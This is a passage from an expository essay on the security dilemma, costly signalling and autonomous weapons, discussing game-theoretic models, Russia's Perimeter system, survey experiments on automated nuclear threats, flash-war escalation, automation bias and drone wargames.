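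The two models therefore imply opposite policies, and the choice between them depends on the rival's motives, which outsiders cannot observe. Those motives may remain unclear even in hindsight. Writers often present the First World War as a spiral, but the historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany wanted to expand. Jervis thought this dispute partly misleading because German leaders believed that attacking gave a large advantage, so they saw war as the best way both to gain influence and to avoid losing it.

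### Attack, defence and the four worlds

The severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Offence has it when destroying a rival's army and taking its land is easier than protecting one's own. Jervis divided this into cost (whether a dollar spent on defence offsets a dollar the rival spends on attack) and timing (whether it is better to strike first or to wait). Cost matters most for arms races. If defence is cheaper, each side can answer a build-up with a smaller one, and the competition dies down. Timing matters most in a crisis, when a government that believes in striking first is afraid to wait.

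The other variable is whether anyone can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. If a country that wants only to defend itself buys different weapons from one that plans to attack, its purchases reveal something about its aims. Together the variables produce four possible worlds:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive forces look alike | "Doubly dangerous": peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and may feel they must strike first | The dilemma remains, but a state's weapons add more to its own safety than they take from its rival's |
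| Offensive and defensive forces look different | No dilemma, but aggression may succeed; peaceful states can buy defensive weapons and watch for others who do not | "Doubly stable": peaceful states can protect themselves without threatening anyone, and aggressors give themselves away |

Beliefs about technology can matter more than the technology itself. Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous world because its leaders expected whoever moved first to win quickly. Trenches and machine guns proved them wrong. Jervis argued that if they had understood the weapons they already owned, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into enemy territory.

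In his main nuclear example, a land-based missile could destroy other land-based missiles, so each new one threatened the rival's second-strike capability (its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack). Missiles on submarines did not threaten other submarines, because hunting submarines takes different equipment. A state could choose not to buy that equipment to show that it had no plan for a first strike. But navies also hunt submarines to protect merchant ships, and they study how to hunt them to learn whether their own are safe.

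Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, disputes the view that a strong defence makes trust easier. He argues that when defence has the advantage, every state buys defensive weapons, including those with aggressive aims, so a peaceful state has to make large concessions to stand out. He concludes that states can reveal their motives safely only when offensive and defensive forces differ and neither has the advantage. This limits reassurance, but when the forces differ and defence has the advantage, states also have less need to know each other's motives, since an attack would probably fail.

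### When restraint pays

Jervis explained the problem with a story from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters surrounds a stag. If they all stay at their posts, they will eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Every hunter would rather have the stag, but one who doubts the others will stay should chase the rabbit. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or assurance game. But in a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating no matter what the other does, so reassurance cannot help if they play only once.

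Suppose two states must each decide whether to build autonomous strike weapons. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for one of them.

| | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 4 | 0 |
| State arms | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival restrains. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, while arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is at least as good as arming when *p* is at least 2/3. A state that sees only a 60% chance of restraint therefore does better on average by arming. If its rival thinks the same way, both arm and get 2 each, when mutual restraint would have given them 4 each.

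A good defence makes trust less risky. If bunkers and interceptor drones raise the payoff for restraining alone from 0 to 1, restraint is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), and the threshold falls to 1/2. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait to see what other powers intended because the sea protected it, while Austria could not because it had strong neighbours on every side.

A deterrent instead reduces the temptation to arm. Suppose the payoff for restraining alone is again 0, but the rival can punish a state that arms while the rival restrains, so that arming alone brings 1 instead of 3. Arming is then worth *p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 − *p*, and restraint is better once *p* exceeds 2/5.

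With these numbers the deterrent does more for peace than the defence, but this assumes that the deterrent itself frightens nobody. Weapons that can punish an attack can often be used to strike first, which makes it worse to be the side without them. If the payoff for restraining alone fell from 0 to −1 and nothing else changed, the threshold would rise to 3/4.

A few real aggressors can also lead other states to attack out of fear. Baliga and Sjöström analyse a case in which striking first brings an advantage and each state knows its own cost of attacking but not its rival's. There is a small chance that a state will attack whatever happens. States with low costs attack because they fear meeting such a state, states with somewhat higher costs attack because they fear the low-cost states, and so on. Under some assumptions every state attacks, although all would have preferred that none did.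 Baliga and Sjöström call this the Hobbesian trap.

### What a new weapon does to trust

So far *p* has been fixed, but a rival revises it when it sees what a state builds. Suppose that in the next round of purchases a peaceful state will restrain and an aggressive one will arm. The rival's *p* is then the probability it assigns to the state being peaceful. That probability starts at 0.7, just high enough for the rival to restrain.

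The state now fields a drone swarm that could destroy the rival's air bases in a first strike. Peaceful states sometimes build such a weapon out of fear, say with a chance of 0.6, while aggressive states build it with a chance of 0.9. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the new belief:

(0.7 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.42 / 0.69 ≈ 0.61

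This is below 2/3, so a rival that would have held back now arms. The rival is responding rationally to real evidence, because aggressive states are more likely to build the swarm.

If the swarm also works as a deterrent, the threshold falls to 2/5, and the rival, whose belief is 0.61, still shows restraint. A weapon can therefore reduce a rival's trust and still keep the peace. Repeated deployments are dangerous, however. If each new swarm counted as equally strong new evidence but added no further deterrence, the rival's belief would drop to about 0.32 after the fourth swarm, and it would arm.

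Now suppose the state accepts inspection instead of building the swarm. If the probability of accepting is 0.8 for peaceful states and 0.2 for aggressive ones, the rival's belief that the state is peaceful becomes 0.56 / 0.62, or about 0.90. Accepting inspection is persuasive because aggressive states would usually refuse it. It would be far less persuasive if inspectors could not find what matters, which is a serious problem with software.

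Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, turned this reasoning into a general theory of costly signals. He found that reassurance works if trustworthy states will take greater risks to cooperate than untrustworthy ones. Jervis had suggested breaking a large agreement into small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. Kydd added that a step can be too small, because an aggressor will make a trivial concession to lull its rival. A very large concession, however, may be too dangerous even for a peaceful state. In a 2005 book, he argued that a suitable size always exists between these extremes, however little the two sides trust each other.

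Kydd and Glaser both think states can find such signals in practice. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) lists several from Kydd and Glaser's work, including cutting military spending, passing up easy chances to expand and investing mainly in defensive technology. An expansionist state gives up more by taking any of these steps than a state that wants to keep what it has. Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about one another, reply that the right conditions for such signals hardly ever occur.

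To test the theory, Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play Kydd's game for money at Purdue University. The computer paired them at random and made each player either benign, with the payoffs of a stag hunt, or hostile, with those of a prisoner's dilemma. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was benign, which was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. They chose whether to cooperate in each of two rounds, and the first-round stakes ranged from a fifth of the second-round stakes to double them.

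Cooperating in the first round was indeed a more reliable sign that a player was benign when the stakes were higher. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes, but nearly 85% at the highest. As Kydd had predicted, pairs of benign players cooperated most in the second round after a first round with middling stakes. But when players began with only a 1/3 chance of a benign partner, 60–80% of the benign pairs failed to cooperate even after those middling stakes. Students playing for about a dollar are a poor substitute for a cabinet in a crisis, but they knew the exact odds and saw each other's moves without error. Governments have neither advantage, so deep distrust is probably at least as hard for them to overcome.

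### Why autonomous weapons are hard to interpret

Autonomous weapons mostly belong in the row of Jervis's table where offensive and defensive forces look alike. Their autonomy lies in software, so satellite images can show how many aircraft a country has but not whether they need pilots, and a software update could change that overnight. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that military AI is hard to distinguish from civilian AI. Having autonomous weapons also reveals little about a country's aims, because many countries have them. The political scientist Michael Horowitz said in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s.

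The same airframe can also be used for defence or attack. A one-way attack drone that could hit Russian armour inside Estonia could also hit a barracks across the border. Range and design still give some indication of intent. A short-range interceptor built to ram other drones doesn't threaten cities, so a government that wanted to reassure its neighbours could buy more interceptors and fewer long-range drones. But interceptors can also protect an invading army, so buying them is an imperfect sign of defensive intent.

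Whether autonomous weapons favour offence or defence remains unsettled. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, called this one of the most important open questions about AI and security. The war in Ukraine has since supplied some evidence. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) notes that cheap drones and dense sensor coverage now inflict ruinous losses on massed armoured assaults, which favours the defender. Yet in June 2025 Ukraine hid drones in trucks and used them to attack bombers at bases deep inside Russia. Jervis's questions about cost and timing may therefore have different answers here. Drones can make land cheaper to hold while still rewarding a surprise attack on airfields, so two countries with good defences against invasion might still fear each other in a crisis.

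Horowitz's "When Speed Kills" (2019) examines how autonomous weapons could affect arms races and deterrence. According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he concentrated on their potential for faster operations and less human control over battlefield choices. A force that fights at machine speed can win sooner, but Horowitz warned, in remarks reported by NTI's *Risky Business*, that it can also lose sooner. A government that expects to lose within hours risks defeat if it waits for clear evidence of its rival's intentions. It may prefer to strike first, or at least to authorise its machines to fire earlier.

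The fear can spread to nuclear forces. Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. Drones that track mobile missile launchers, or sensors that listen for submarines, could weaken that confidence even if a rival bought them for a conventional war. Jervis saw the same problem with anti-submarine equipment, and the drones extend it to missiles on land.

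Horowitz also gives reasons for calm. A mobile launcher can drive away while an attacker arranges a strike, and small underwater vehicles lack the power and communications to follow submarines reliably. Faster detection of a missile launch might give leaders more time to think. He concedes that there is still too little evidence to say which effects will prevail. But a state's behaviour depends on how safe it feels, so a technology that cannot find submarines could still provoke a rival that believes it works.

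Some of the pressure to arm early may fade by itself. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz considered the possibility that military uses of AI will spread quickly because private companies drive its development. The first country to adopt them would then gain little lasting advantage. This would weaken the case for racing to build AI weapons, but not the case for firing them first once both sides have them.

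### The United States and China

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* reports the defence analyst Paul Scharre's view that American and Chinese competition in AI, often called an arms race, is better described as a "security dilemma". AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon that can be counted, and military spending on it has not grown at the abnormal rates that mark real arms races.

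*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) applies the dilemma to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. If the first country to build it might dominate the others, each has reason to fear that a rival will build it first. The paper argues that if the United States decides to race, it could lose, it could provoke a war, or humans could lose control of the AI because hurried developers neglected safety.

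The danger of losing control changes the assurance game because the winner of this race might be ruined along with everyone else, whereas a hunter who chases the rabbit at least gets to eat it. If that risk lowers both payoffs for arming in the original table by one point, restraint becomes the better choice once *p* reaches 1/3 instead of 2/3. This helps only if leaders believe in the risk, and Rendall and colleagues expect many to dismiss it as science fiction.

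They argue that China's public words and actions do not yet suggest a race to superintelligence, and that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also point out that Washington has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government determined to win at any cost would not do. But they worry that American talk of a race could frighten Beijing into joining one, as the spiral model would predict. Their evidence about China is mostly public, though, and a secret programme might leave the same public record.

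Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing research on AI safety, among other steps. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think sharing safety research would likewise signal a wish to avoid a race. By Kydd's reasoning, though, the signal would be fairly weak, because even a country bent on winning would have a reason to share. As Rendall and colleagues say, no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence. Sharing the research could still make everyone safer, which may be the better argument for it.

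Supporters of racing think weakness is the greater danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely because a healthy lead would give it time to work on safety and a strong negotiating position. He feared that superintelligence could otherwise make a dictatorship permanent. That year, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The political scientist Graham Allison has written that the United States "can compete—and win".

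American officials had a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought that the United States could survive a temporary Soviet lead, while supporters said that if the Russians got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". This disagreement matters in the assurance game because the worse it is to restrain alone, the more trust restraint requires. If restraining alone brings −10 instead of 0, restraint is the better choice only when *p* is at least 12/13, or about 0.92. Even the rival that raised the belief in its peaceful aims to 0.90 by accepting inspection would not be trusted enough.

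The case for racing is therefore strongest if second place means permanent defeat. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that it does, including that spies might soon erase any lead and James Fearon's argument that nuclear powers could find countermeasures to protect their deterrents. They also object that Aschenbrenner's plan seems to assume that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first.

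## Are threats more believable when a machine will carry them out?

Nuclear threats against another nuclear power are often hard to believe when anything less than survival is at stake, because a government that carries one out risks its own destruction. In 1999 Pakistan moved troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping its nuclear arsenal would make India accept the change, but India fought back. In theory, a leader could make a nuclear threat believable by handing the launch decision to a machine that would follow its program regardless of the consequences.

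### Throwing away the steering wheel

Schelling explained the idea with the game of chicken. Two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses, but if neither swerves they both die. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window for all to see will probably win, because only the other driver can now prevent the crash. In *Deterrence in the Drone Age*, the political scientist Amy Zegart (2014) recalls another of Schelling's examples, an army that burns the bridge behind it so that it cannot retreat.

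Leaders can make a threat more believable by making it harder to back down, which strategists call tying one's hands. Most ways of doing this still leave somebody a choice. A president who threatens war in public can still back down, though she will be embarrassed, and officers told to launch on their own authority may refuse. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, argue that an automated launch system would tie a leader's hands more tightly, and they quote the political scientist Dan Reiter's remark that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

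A machine can make a threat more effective without making it certain to be carried out. Suppose that crossing a rival's red line is worth 1 to a government if nothing happens and −9 if the rival strikes, while holding back is worth 0. Crossing is then worthwhile on average only if the chance of a strike is below 10%. If the government thinks a human leader would strike with a probability of 5%, it will cross. If automation raises that figure to 15%, it will hold back, even though it still expects to get away with crossing. But the tactic works only if just one side uses it, as in a game of chicken, where both drivers die if both throw away their steering wheels.

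### The Soviet Dead Hand

The best-known real system of this kind is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built and Russia still has. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, uses that name for the whole Soviet approach to nuclear command and describes Perimeter as one of several ways to deliver a launch order. On his account, retaliation would work as follows:

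1. Early-warning systems detect a missile attack, and the leadership issues a "preliminary command". This launches nothing, but it enables command centres to transmit a launch order.
2. The command centres wait for that order from the central command post.
3. If they lose contact with the leadership and have firm evidence of an attack, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, they can issue the order themselves.
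4. Perimeter's rockets fly over the country and broadcast the order by radio. Missiles that have survived in their silos launch without any action by their crews.

According to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), the Soviets rehearsed the last step on 13 November 1984. A radio station near Moscow sent the order to a communications rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to a long-range missile there, which launched from its silo toward a test area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, which were 40 minutes apart and at first looked like an unremarkable test.

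Accounts differ on how much the system left for people to decide. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a system that monitored radiation, seismic shocks and air pressure, and checked whether its link to the leadership still worked. If the link was dead, launch authority passed to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. An article in West Hawaii Today (2012) about Valery Yarynich, a Soviet missile officer who visited those bunkers in the early 1980s, likewise describes a handful of duty officers making the decision. Blair describes a smaller role for people, in which a small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures" while the equipment forms and sends the order.

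Podvig doubts that this difference matters much. If an officer deep inside a mountain has orders to turn a key when a red light comes on, a wire from the light to the lock would do nearly the same job. But an officer can refuse, and Podvig mentions that the Rocket Forces' command centre once sent a preliminary command by mistake and only one missile division acted on it. The human therefore makes the system safer but also makes the threat a little less certain.

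Soviet officials did consider removing the human. *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), an earlier post on Podvig's website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, quotes a 1985 Communist Party document in which Oleg Belyakov complained that planners had neglected a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system", which leaders would switch on in a crisis "with a notification to the adversary". The post concludes that the Soviet Union never built it. Podvig now writes that the command system could already work automatically in the 1980s but that the Soviets did not operate it that way. Victor Khalin, a retired Russian general, has said that a recently upgraded reserve command bunker in the Urals can now work in either mode.

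That upgrade made headlines in September 2026. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) used procurement records to show that the steel the Russian military bought for the bunker between 2018 and 2024 was enough to build three Eiffel Towers. Podvig objects to the word "reactivated" because Russia never switched the system off, and he does not think it is paranoid to want a command post that can survive an attack.

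Belyakov's parenthesis about telling the adversary matters most for deterrence. Yarynich thought it "utter stupidity" to keep the Dead Hand secret, since it could deter only an enemy who knew about it. Blair described it in the *New York Times* in October 1993, nearly two years after the Soviet Union ended. Perimeter was therefore mainly a way to ensure retaliation, and Soviet leaders hardly used it to make a threat more believable. The United States relied on people to ensure retaliation. Blair reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions at home.

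### An automated threat over Estonia

Perimeter was meant for retaliation after a nuclear attack, a threat that is fairly believable with or without a machine. Schwartz and Horowitz studied whether automation could also help an aggressor. They asked British citizens and Members of Parliament to imagine that in 2030 Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops in Estonia.

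In one version, Putin would make the final decision himself. In the other, he announces that a computer will make it, and that Russia's AI systems will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirm that he has given the order. In the automated version, they also confirm that the system is on.

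Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times. For the second study, they removed the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override and the original wording could have exaggerated the effect. The MPs also read this milder wording. Each citizen read about either the automated threat or the ordinary one, but there were so few MPs that each read about both, in random order. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the ordinary one.

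| Sample | Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | Support for crossing the line | Chance of a mistaken launch if NATO does not cross it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed crossing, against 10.9% | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant | Higher |
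| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (about 39% for both) | About nine points lower | No significant difference |

The public's answers fit the theory of tied hands fairly well. The MPs' answers are odd, because automation made them more willing to back down without making them think a nuclear strike was any likelier. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimate for the automated threat, since the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer, and that some preferred a limited loss to an uncertain catastrophe. MPs may also have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested neither.

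The effects are limited even in the study most favourable to the theory, where 42% to 47% of citizens still supported crossing the line. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a later summary for a general audience, calls the effects "meaningful but modest".

The imaginary threat could also be either deterrence or compellence. It sounds like deterrence because Putin wants to stop NATO from doing something it has not yet done, but he also wants its members to abandon an existing promise to defend Estonia, which sounds like compellence. The results therefore cannot show whether automation helps one more than the other.

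### Did automation make Russia seem more hostile?

Schwartz and Horowitz had predicted that an automated threat would backfire in the longer run by making people who read about it see Russia as more threatening, want more military spending and be more opposed to giving up Britain's nuclear weapons. In the first study, none of these attitudes changed significantly. If this held generally, it would be bad news, because a government could gain leverage from automation without the usual drawback of making threats, which is that the other side builds up its military.

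Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this result to ceiling and floor effects. People who have just read that Russia has invaded an ally and threatened to fire a nuclear weapon at Britain already see it as very threatening, and few of them want to disarm, so their answers could not differ much. This seems right, but it also means that the result reveals little about hostility in peacetime. The comparison that matters for the security dilemma is between a quiet Russia that keeps humans in charge of its missiles and a quiet Russia that has just automated them, but the experiment compared two extreme threats from an invader. For lack of space, Schwartz and Horowitz did not ask the MPs these questions.

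A survey also leaves out most of what makes a crisis difficult, since respondents don't have to live with the consequences, consult allies or decide within an hour. These respondents also knew that the system was on, whereas a real government would have to guess. Schwartz and Horowitz admit that a state would be unlikely to share the source code of its launch system, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. If automation brings leverage, states also have a reason to claim they have automated systems when they don't. A leader could make the claim more believable by testing the system in view of foreign satellites or announcing it so publicly that a bluff would be humiliating, and spies might confirm it. Schwartz and Horowitz think that even a modest probability could make a target hesitate, as in the example of the 10% threshold, but their experiments did not vary how certain the respondents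 were.

### Cheap weapons and weak resolve

With conventional weapons, machines can make a threat believable for a different reason: carrying it out requires little sacrifice. Yet the theory of costly signals implies that this is a weakness. The American tripwire troops in Cold War Germany "were deployed to die", in Zegart's words, and drones cannot take their place. If Russia shot down fifty drones, no NATO soldier would die, and Moscow might conclude that the alliance did not care very much because it had risked only machines.

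Zegart rejects this conclusion. She argues that a costly deployment may show that a government is willing to start a fight, but not that it will keep fighting once the public tires of casualties. A state with drones can threaten to continue "all day long, with no risk to me", and the threat is believable because it is true. She noted in 2014 that a Reaper drone cost about $12 million, a tenth of the price of an F-22 fighter, and that keeping one American service member in Afghanistan cost $2.1 million a year.

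She later put the question to 259 foreign military officers taking courses at two American military colleges between 2015 and 2017. Zegart's *Cheap fights, credible threats* (2018) reports that they found costly signals less credible than theorists assume, and that drones can show resolve in new ways. The officers' views are useful evidence because they were experienced and came from the kind of governments that might receive such threats, but they were not the leaders who would decide whether to give in. According to Stanford, Zegart's university, she was interested in future drones that would be "essentially unmanned fighter jets", not in the models then flying. Her argument depends on force being cheap, not on autonomy, and applies equally well if a pilot flies the drone from another continent. She also limited her claim to states with armed drones that face states without them, which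 excludes the war between Russia and Ukraine.

*Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* (Sterbenz and Trager, 2019) is mainly about that limit. It starts from the usual condition for a state to be willing to fight, *pv* − *c* > 0, where *p* is the state's chance of winning, *v* is the value of what it would win and *c* is the cost of the war to it. Take a strong state with an 80% chance of winning something worth 10. If the war would cost it 9 in soldiers' lives and money, *pv* − *c* is 8 − 9 = −1, and its threat is a bluff. If autonomous weapons cut the cost to 2, the result is 8 − 2 = 6, and the state would be willing to fight. The weaker state can work this out too, so moving some drones to the border may be enough to convince it that the threat is real.

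Suppose the other side can bomb the strong state's cities, which adds 41 to the cost of war. Autonomous weapons reduce the total from 50 to 43, but the sum is still far below zero. Sending drones to the border is weak evidence that the state will fight in this case, because it could easily send them without being ready for the war that might follow. Sterbenz and Trager expect such rivals to keep using costly signals, above all putting soldiers in harm's way. They argue that willingness to risk lives will become an even stronger signal as machines do more of the fighting.

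This reconciles most of the evidence. Zegart is probably right about a drone power that threatens a country with no means of hitting back, and the older theory is probably right about NATO and Russia. It also suggests that NATO should not use the drones along its eastern border to replace its soldiers there. Although the drones can make an invasion harder, deploying them cannot show that Britain or the United States would accept a larger war for Estonia.

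Believable threats are not always good for peace. Sterbenz and Trager predict that strong states with autonomous weapons will start making threats over minor disputes that were not worth fighting over before. Their diplomacy may also become less persuasive. A private demand is convincing partly because it could go badly for the state that makes it, and a state that expects to win any war easily has little to lose by making one. Such a state may rely instead on its reputation for carrying out threats, and may then fight over something trivial to protect it.

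### Can the target trust the machine to hold fire?

Giving up the ability to back down solves only half of the problem of coercion, because the target must also believe that it will be spared if it complies. A coercer who cannot back down out of fear also cannot hold back when the target complies too slowly. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) argues that whether a target believes an assurance depends on the coercer's power and its reputation for restraint. A leader can earn that reputation by holding back when others comply. A launch system that has never faced a real crisis has no record of restraint, and the target cannot read its code to find out what would trigger it.

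A machine might be easier to trust than a leader in one respect, because it would not attack out of anger or greed after the other side had given way. If both sides knew its exact conditions for attacking, the target would know how to stay safe. But although automation prevents the leader who installed the machine from backing down, he could still change those conditions or follow one successful demand with another.

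An off switch would help, because compliance in a crisis is rarely perfect. If a NATO pilot took off before the order to stand down reached her, a phone call to Moscow might prevent a disaster, as long as somebody there could still stop the launch. But a target that knows about the switch may defy the threat and count on the leader to turn the system off. This is Pauly's assurance dilemma applied to a machine. Perimeter's designers reduced the problem by making the system wait for the preliminary command, which Soviet leaders would normally have given only after they detected an attack. Belyakov's version would have been armed as soon as a crisis began.

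The British survey gives a rough measure of how automation affects assurance. In the first study, automation raised the perceived chance of a nuclear strike by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line, and the perceived chance of a mistaken strike by over 13 points if NATO did not. On these averages, automation increased the perceived danger of complying about as much as that of defying the threat. The MPs did not share this fear of a mistaken launch. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that such fear might help the aggressor, because a frightened target may back down. But backing down makes sense only if it gets the system switched off. If the machine stays on, the target has a reason to destroy it before it can fire.

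## Do autonomous weapons make a crisis more likely to escalate?

To escalate a conflict is to make it more intense or to widen it. A government can do this deliberately, for example by destroying a rival's launch system before it can fire, but many analysts of military AI worry more about crises that escalate although neither government wants them to. Such crises happened before autonomous weapons existed, so these weapons should be compared with the crewed ships and aircraft they replace.

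### How a crisis could get out of hand

Suppose that both sides of NATO's border with Russia have automated forces, and that one night the following happens:

1. A Russian surveillance drone loses its satellite signal and drifts into Estonia.
2. An Estonian interceptor, set to attack anything that crosses the border, rams it.
3. A Russian battery, set to fire at the source of any attack on a Russian aircraft, destroys the interceptor's launcher.
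4. NATO rocket artillery, set to answer incoming fire, destroys the battery.

Every machine has worked as its owner intended, and the generals may learn about the stray drone and the dead gunners at the same time. Strategists call this a "flash war", by analogy with flash crashes on stock exchanges, in which trading programs react to one another and prices collapse within minutes. Neither army could have ruled it out by testing its own weapons, because the sequence depends on settings that the other army keeps secret. People can stop the escalation if they must approve each shot and have enough time to think. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists flash wars among the common fears about military AI but says researchers have done little to test those fears.

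Speed can also put pressure on leaders far from the fighting. Horowitz warns that a government might adopt launch on warning (firing before the enemy's missiles land) or pre-delegation (giving commanders authority to fire in advance) if it fears losing a conventional war before it can decide what to do with its nuclear weapons. Both save time by removing chances to discover a mistake. People in a hurry also rely more on intuition than on deliberate reasoning.

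Autonomous weapons may also remove some of the signals that the two sides use to read each other. Both sides know that attacking a crewed warship is a serious step because it could kill sailors. *Summary Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, from CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, notes that the lack of a crew affects how people value a system. A captain might therefore sink an uncrewed boat that he would have left alone with sailors aboard, without knowing whether its owner sees it as equipment or as part of the fleet. Signals of restraint also become harder to read. If a crewed ship takes fire and doesn't shoot back, its captain has probably decided to hold back, but a drone that does the same may just have lost its radio link.

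### Petrov and the trusted machine

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's Oko satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lt. Col. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He doubted that the Americans would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he knew that the system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missiles. Horowitz thinks that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the system. This is hard to know because his superiors would still have had to decide what to do, but they would have had only minutes to decide, with a report that an attack was under way.

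Oko did not use AI, and a modern system might have recognised the sunlight. But AI learns from examples, and there are no examples of a large nuclear attack, so developers would have to train it on simulations. It might then make errors in the situations that nobody had thought to simulate.

Even a good warning system will give mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose that an attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening on any given day, and that the system never misses one but raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days it would raise about 100 false alarms and one true one, so about 1% of alarms would be real. If engineers cut the false alarms to one day in 10,000, operators would go 27 years on average without seeing one, yet about ten of every eleven alarms would still be false. An officer who had never known the system to be wrong would find it much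 harder to judge an alarm false, as Petrov did.

Psychologists call this excessive trust automation bias. In experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, which Horowitz cites, people monitored instruments with or without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid did worse. They missed events that it had not pointed out, and followed its advice even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz attributes such incidents to false confidence in the system that identified aircraft as friend or foe.

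Horowitz expects automation bias to be worst while a technology is new and exciting. After some accidents, people may trust it too little, but with experience their trust should come to match its performance. He allows that a little too much doubt could be useful in missile warning. But doubt can also lead to war if people dismiss a better sensor's correct report that no missiles are coming and act on an older sensor's false alarm.

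### What people did in wargames

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) uses these incidents to introduce a theory called "remote-controlled restraint". In this theory, a government that loses a drone has lost less than one that loses a crewed aircraft, so it has less need to weaken the attacker or prove its resolve. Its officials are also less angry and can more easily keep the matter quiet, because nobody has been killed or captured. After Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, President Trump said that "we had nobody in the drone" and that a crew would have made a big difference.

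Lin-Greenberg tested the theory by running the same wargame several times and changing one detail. According to Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019), he randomly assigned 28 participants with military experience to seven teams for the 2017 games. Each team had to respond after a fictional country shot down an American aircraft. Three teams learned it was an MC-12 reconnaissance plane and that its four crew members had died, while the others learned it was a drone.

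All three teams that had lost a crew approved strikes on the other country's forces, and two also sent troops into enemy territory to recover the wreckage and the bodies. One Army colonel said, "The gloves are off." The teams that had lost a drone were much more restrained and often discussed the loss almost flippantly. A survey experiment with military officers supported the result. In an article for War on the Rocks, Lin-Greenberg concluded that using drones instead of crewed aircraft can make a crisis more stable.

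Seven teams is a very small sample, although the difference between them was large and fits what Russia did in 2015. The games also compared a lost drone with four deaths, which is a bigger limitation. If the crew had ejected safely, the teams that lost a crewed aircraft might have been almost as calm as those that lost a drone. The games therefore show that officers are slow to retaliate for a lost drone, but not that a crewed aircraft always makes a crisis worse.

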